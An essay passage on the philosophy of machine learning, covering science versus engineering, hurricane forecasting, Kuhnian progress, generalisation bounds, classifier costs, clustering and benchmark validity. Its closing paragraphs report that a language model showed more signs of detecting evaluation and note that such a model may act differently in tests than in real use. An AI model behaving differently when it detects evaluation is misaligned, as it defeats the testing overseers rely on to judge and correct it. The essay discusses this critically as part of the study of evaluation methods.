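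Science and engineering can also pass mistakes to each other. Mattioli discusses programs that supposedly read emotions from faces. Many of their designers assume that there are a few basic emotions, each with its own facial expression, a theory that psychologists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett reject. If people label the training photographs according to this theory, a classifier can match every label without providing any evidence that the theory is true. Engineers have thus built a disputed idea from psychology into their machines, where it is harder to question.

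### Prediction without comprehension

In *How scientists are brought back into science* (2020), the philosopher Mieke Boon raises a more general doubt about what machine learning can contribute. She is replying to the journalist Chris Anderson, who claimed in 2008 that scientists with enough data would no longer need theories. Boon thinks strict empiricists can hardly avoid his conclusion, because they hold that theories only summarize observations, and a machine can often do this better. If Robert Boyle had fed his gas measurements to a learning machine, it could have predicted new ones, and no one would have needed a gas law or the idea of colliding molecules.

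Boon answers that people need knowledge for much more than prediction. They also use it to ask questions, design interventions and see that one problem resembles another, and for this they must understand it. Even someone who averages thermometer readings to conclude that lead melts at 327.5 °C assumes that a melting point is characteristic of a substance, and that the readings vary because of the apparatus and not the lead.

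Mattioli argues that engineers and medical researchers need comprehensible knowledge as much as physicists do, so a model that nobody understands falls short for all of them. Her objection therefore does not classify machine learning as engineering rather than science. She gives the example of a medical model that suggested pneumonia patients with asthma needed less care. These patients had done better because hospitals treated them more intensively. The prediction was accurate, but a doctor who withheld treatment because of it could have killed someone.

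Part of Boon's argument is out of date, because AI systems now do several of the jobs she reserved for human scientists, including designing experiments. This weakens her claim about people more than her claim about opaque models, since any researchers, human or not, need knowledge in a form that can help them choose the next experiment.

Mattioli is more hopeful and calls machine learning a "knowledge-generating practice" that finds regularities in data and extends them to new cases, much as scientists do. But Mattioli also writes that science aims at understanding, while machine learning practitioners prioritize prediction and judge a model by its performance rather than its truth. Pelillo's editorial described a similar opposition between truth and use as largely left behind, yet it reappears in a thesis he supervised eleven years later.

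### A hurricane model

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a good test of Boon's objection, though it is too recent for Pelillo, Scantamburlo and Schiaffonati to have used. According to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts through early September 2026, by as much as 30 percent at five days. It was only about as accurate as the official forecasts in predicting how strong storms would be.

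Traditional models calculate a storm's future from equations for the movement of air and heat. Google DeepMind's model instead uses patterns from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms (*WeatherNext*, 2026). The meteorologist Brian McNoldy told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that relying on it makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable" because they like to know why an answer is right.

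Science contributed a good deal to the engineering of the AI hurricane model, even though the finished product does not use the equations of physics. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center points out in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that physics-based models provided the baseline on which developers trained the AI models.

It is less clear whether engineering has fed science in return. An accurate forecast of where a hurricane will go does not explain why it goes there, but Google DeepMind's model has given meteorologists something to explain. They had thought that accurate forecasts of a storm's strength depended mainly on a very fine grid, because the processes that drive it take place close to the storm's core. The model uses grid squares of 28 by 28 kilometres, which the company describes as 100 times coarser than those of traditional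 models, and a smaller version does well with squares 111 kilometres across. Google DeepMind says that why this works is an open research question. In Laudan's terms this is an empirical problem, and it exists only because engineers built the model.

The result also adds a little to meteorology directly. If the model forecasts strength well from coarse data, those data must contain more information about a storm's future strength than meteorologists had supposed. As with fixed wings and flight, the result shows what is enough for a good forecast but doesn't explain how storms gain strength. DeepMind has released the model, so researchers can alter the starting conditions, such as the moisture around a storm, and see how the forecast changes. They would be studying the model, though, and would still have to check whether real storms respond the same way.

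Forecasters also have a practical interest in the answer. The meteorologist Michael Lowry told Meszaros that they do not know why the model gets a forecast right or wrong. Until someone finds out, they have little besides its past record for judging when to distrust it, and that record may be a poor guide to storms unlike those in the training data.

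## What the argument implies for progress and testing

Pelillo, Scantamburlo and Schiaffonati close their 2015 paper with remarks on progress and performance evaluation, which Pelillo calls "speculations" in his editorial. In the abstract, Pelillo and colleagues put "progress" in quotation marks, perhaps because they doubted its usual meaning. In the editorial, Pelillo also contrasts "incremental scientific progress" with "true scientific progress", which he thinks researchers can delay by neglecting philosophy. He refers readers to the opening paper when he discusses doubts about "natural" truth in data analysis. Anything more specific is an inference from the three authors' other work.

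### Progress as problems solved

Pelillo, Scantamburlo and Schiaffonati probably measured progress by problems solved rather than by closeness to the truth. Scantamburlo writes in her thesis that science comes closer to technology when people express its progress in terms of "immanent goals", an idea she credits to Laudan. People can tell when they have reached such a goal. For example, anyone can check whether this year's program misreads fewer digits than last year's. Laudan thought people could not tell when they had reached the truth.

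*On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) applies the same idea to brain science. On this view, a theory is a tool, and researchers should ask which problems it can solve, how easy it is to use and how good its solutions are. Every problem has criteria for an acceptable solution, which scientists have to keep reviewing. This may be why Pelillo and colleagues discussed progress and performance evaluation together, since if progress consists of solved problems, whoever designs the tests strongly influences what counts as progress.

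A field can also appear to progress quickly by choosing easy problems, though sometimes that is perfectly sensible, as with Pavlidis's bar codes.

### Whether the field is mature

Pelillo and Scantamburlo approached progress differently in a 2013 paper on machine learning, which became the fourth chapter of Scantamburlo's thesis. They drew on Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who denied that sciences grow by steady accumulation. Kuhn thought that scientists spend long periods solving puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm. When too many important puzzles remain unsolved, they lose confidence in the paradigm and eventually replace it. He called acquiring a paradigm a sign of a field's maturity.

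People more often call a field mature when it has good experimental methods. Machine learning did well by that standard in 2013. A public repository at the University of California, Irvine, held 244 data sets, and researchers had moved from simple accuracy scores to statistical tests and more detailed measures of error. But Pelillo and Scantamburlo thought it naive to equate being scientific with being experimental. Kuhn's standard doesn't test for truth either, since by his definition Aristotle's physics was as mature as today's.

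In the narrower of Kuhn's two senses, a paradigm is an achievement that other researchers take as a model. Machine learning has had several. Pelillo and Scantamburlo's tutorial slides, *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (2016), list neural networks, kernel methods, random forests and deep learning. In *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, Cristianini studied the contents of the field's longest-running conference series and argues that researchers learn from such success stories which questions to ask and what answers to expect.

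In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a community shares, including beliefs that its members rarely state. Pelillo and Scantamburlo also identified one such belief, the Aristotelian belief in essential properties, which Watanabe had noticed before them. It leads researchers to describe each object by a list of features and treat the object as a point in space. Two points that are both close to a third can't be very far apart, but similarity doesn't always work this way. A centaur is quite like a man and quite like a horse, yet a man is not much like a horse. Physicists, biologists and psychologists had made progress by giving up essences, and Pelillo and Scantamburlo saw early signs that machine learning researchers were doing the same, through methods that start from similarities.

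Pelillo and Scantamburlo concluded that the field is mature in both senses, but that its broad paradigm may be holding it back. The change they hoped for has happened only in part. Deep networks replaced hand-designed features with learned ones, but they still represent objects as lists of numbers. Pelillo and Scantamburlo also admitted that no single paradigm had ever guided the whole field, although Kuhn's account seems to require one, and suggested that Laudan's idea of competing research traditions might fit better.

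### Three claims about one machine

A researcher who says a digit reader works may mean that it recognizes digits the way people do, that it will do well on new digits, or that it will sort a post office's mail well enough. They may want to make all three claims, but each needs a different test.

To support the claim about people, the researcher has to compare the machine's behaviour with people's, including their mistakes. Scantamburlo and the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Todd Bailey made a similar comparison by running psychological models and clustering programs on the same data. Two approximations of the same psychological model gave clearly different results, though in principle they should have agreed. An engineer could keep whichever approximation was more useful, but Scantamburlo thought a scientist should ask why they differed.

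Mathematics can give some support to the claim about new digits. In their slides, Pelillo and Scantamburlo present a theorem that limits how far a classifier's error rate on new cases can exceed its error rate on the training examples. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

√[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples and h, the "VC dimension", measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can divide into two classes in every possible way. For straight lines on a sheet of paper, h is 3, because lines can divide the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but cannot divide any four points in all sixteen.

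With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap for straight lines is at most about 6 percentage points. For flat boundaries between digits on a grid of 256 cells, h is 257 and the limit rises to about 37 points, which is too loose to be very useful. A test on fresh digits is far more precise. If the classifier misreads 200 of 10,000, its true error rate is very probably between 1.7 and 2.3 percent.

Both the theorem and the test assume that future cases come from the same source as the examples. A post office can't rely on this, because it may start to receive letters from a country where people write a bar through their 7s. In some applications, the machine changes the cases it will receive. Pelillo's editorial describes a paper by Loizos Michael on predictions that affect what they predict, as in elections, the stock market and spam filtering. A spam filter can do very well on last year's messages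 and then fail because spammers have learned to get past it.

### When the more accurate classifier is worse

A test of usefulness also has to account for the consequences of mistakes. Suppose two classifiers screen 1,000 people for a disease that 50 of them have.

| | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 40 | 10 | 95% | 810 |
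| Classifier B | 5 | 75 | 92% | 175 |

A is more accurate, but B is much cheaper. B is the better choice when a miss costs more than about 1.9 times as much as a false alarm. A program that told all 1,000 people they were healthy would also be 95 percent accurate, but useless for screening.

Anyone who ranks classifiers by accuracy is making a value judgment by treating missing a sick person and raising a false alarm as equally bad. Accuracy also depends on how common the disease is. If 500 of the 1,000 people had the disease and each classifier's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, A's accuracy would fall to about 60 percent, while B's would be about 91 percent.

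Researchers can partly separate a classifier's ability from its purpose with a ROC curve, one of the measures whose growing use Scantamburlo noted. Many classifiers give each case a score and flag those above a threshold. The curve plots the share of sick people correctly flagged against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged, for every threshold. A and B might be the same program with different thresholds. The curve shows how well the program tells the sick from the healthy, and a hospital can choose a threshold based on the consequences of missed cases and false alarms.

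### Clustering without correct answers

In clustering, there may be no correct labels to count mistakes against. von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, asked whether a general scientific procedure could compare the quality of clustering methods. They saw the main obstacle as context, meaning why people group their data and how they will use the groups. They concluded that researchers should always study clustering together with its end use, much as Pavlidis advised for pattern recognition as a whole.

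Suppose eleven houses stand along a road, one at each kilometre from 1 to 10 and the last at kilometre 12. A council that wants to build two wells might group them with k-means, a common method that minimises the total squared distance from the houses to the centres of their groups. It would put the first six houses in one group and the other five in the second. An archaeologist looking for separate settlements might instead divide the houses at the widest gap, leaving the last one on its own, and neither grouping would be a mistake.

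Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, would call the council's aim constructive and the archaeologist's aim realist. This distinction resembles the one between engineering and science, and Hennig finds it just as gradual. Marxists think social classes really exist, while others use them as a convenient way to describe inequality. Even someone with a realist aim has to decide what counts as a real group, because the same objects can usually be divided into real categories in many ways.

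Even when researchers know exactly how the data arose, they still have to choose what counts as a cluster. Hennig constructs an example from five overlapping bell-shaped sources, which together have four peaks and three separate dense regions, so a researcher could reasonably count five, four or three clusters. Hennig is also sceptical of a common test in which researchers hide the labels of a familiar data set, such as measurements of 150 irises of three kinds, and see whether a clustering program can recover them. The labelled classes may not form distinct groups in the measurements, and other groupings may be just as legitimate.

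Hennig thinks clustering becomes scientific when researchers say openly what kind of cluster they want and then check whether the data contain such clusters. He has advised researchers who realised that small clusters were useless to them only after their method had produced some. He thinks they were right to change the method, but would normally need new data to convince anyone else of the result. His approach seems better than requiring an end use from the start, because people often explore data before they know what they will do with it.

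He also defends comparing methods without a particular application in mind, because this shows what each method tends to do. K-means, for instance, favours round groups of similar size. He objects only to reducing such comparisons to a single ranking. Isabelle Guyon, who had stressed end use in 2012, later joined Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues (2018) in recommending how to benchmark clustering methods, so she evidently did not think that the importance of context ruled out benchmarks.

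Scantamburlo suggests using human judgments as a standard when nobody has a particular application in mind. This makes good sense for modeling human categorization but is less convincing for other purposes. People vary considerably when they group dots on a page, as Hennig notes, and their intuitions about distance may not carry over to other kinds of data.

### Experiments on robots

Schiaffonati (2015), in *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing*, argues that people who build machines often have to experiment without a clear hypothesis. Her question came from earlier work with Verdicchio, *Computing and Experiments* (2013), on how experiments bear on whether computing is a science. In a controlled experiment, researchers state what they expect and vary the relevant factors themselves. Some software engineers run experiments this way. To find out whether standard design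 solutions help programmers, one team repeated an earlier experiment with 44 paid professionals instead of 29 volunteers, and with a real programming environment instead of pen and paper.

By contrast, Schiaffonati reports that none of the experiments reviewed from ten years of conference papers on autonomous mobile robots was properly controlled. She attributes this partly to the field's immaturity but mostly to the robots' surroundings. A search-and-rescue robot programmed to avoid straight-sided obstacles may meet a round one. If it crashes, the cause may be a bad decision, a faulty movement or a software bug, and the designer could hardly have listed every such case beforehand.

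Schiaffonati calls such tests "explorative experiments". They aim to find out what an artifact can do and how it interacts with its environment when no adequate theory exists. Builders exercise some of the control only after the artifact is in use, by watching what happens and adjusting it. She classes these tests among experiments that directly guide action, a category she takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In these experiments, people try out something they might really do to see whether it achieves a goal they really have.

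Hansson's own example is a trial of a painkiller, which doctors can control very tightly, so a practical aim doesn't require looser methods. The robot tests are exploratory because the environment is complex and theory is lacking, and biologists face both problems. Explorative experiments are also open to bias, because the people running them have usually built the machine, and without a hypothesis stated in advance they can easily find something to call a success. The results are more trustworthy as a source of hypotheses than as proof that the machine works.

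### The case for shared benchmarks

A benchmark, meaning a shared data set or task with a score, guards against some of this. If two teams test digit readers on digits of their own choosing, the better score may only reflect neater handwriting, which can't happen when both use the same digits. Schiaffonati welcomes the growing use of public data in robotics for this reason.

Benchmarks also help researchers build on each other's work. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. The winning error rate fell from about 26 percent in 2011 to under 4 percent in 2015. The largest drop came in 2012, when a deep network beat programs that relied on hand-designed features, and many researchers changed their methods as a result. In Kuhn's terms, a shared test helped one paradigm replace another, which would have been much harder if each side had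 chosen its own test.

But a benchmark can compare systems fairly without measuring the ability people think it measures. For *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Only about 16 percent of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so for the rest, readers could not easily tell whether a difference between models was real or due to luck.

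In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Its staff had examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. They also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original programmers' fixes from memory. The faulty tests made scores too low, and the memorized fixes made them too high. A model that recalls a fix is like a digit reader that looks up stored pictures, and its score is weak evidence of how well it will do on new tasks.

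Even a benchmark without such faults may not predict how a model will behave in use. In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A digit classifier treats a scanned 3 the same way in a test as in a post office, but a model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in the two. Adding more test cases of the same kind would not reveal the difference. The model's developers also have to monitor it in use, as Schiaffonati recommends for robots, and this is safe only if they can limit the harm it might do.
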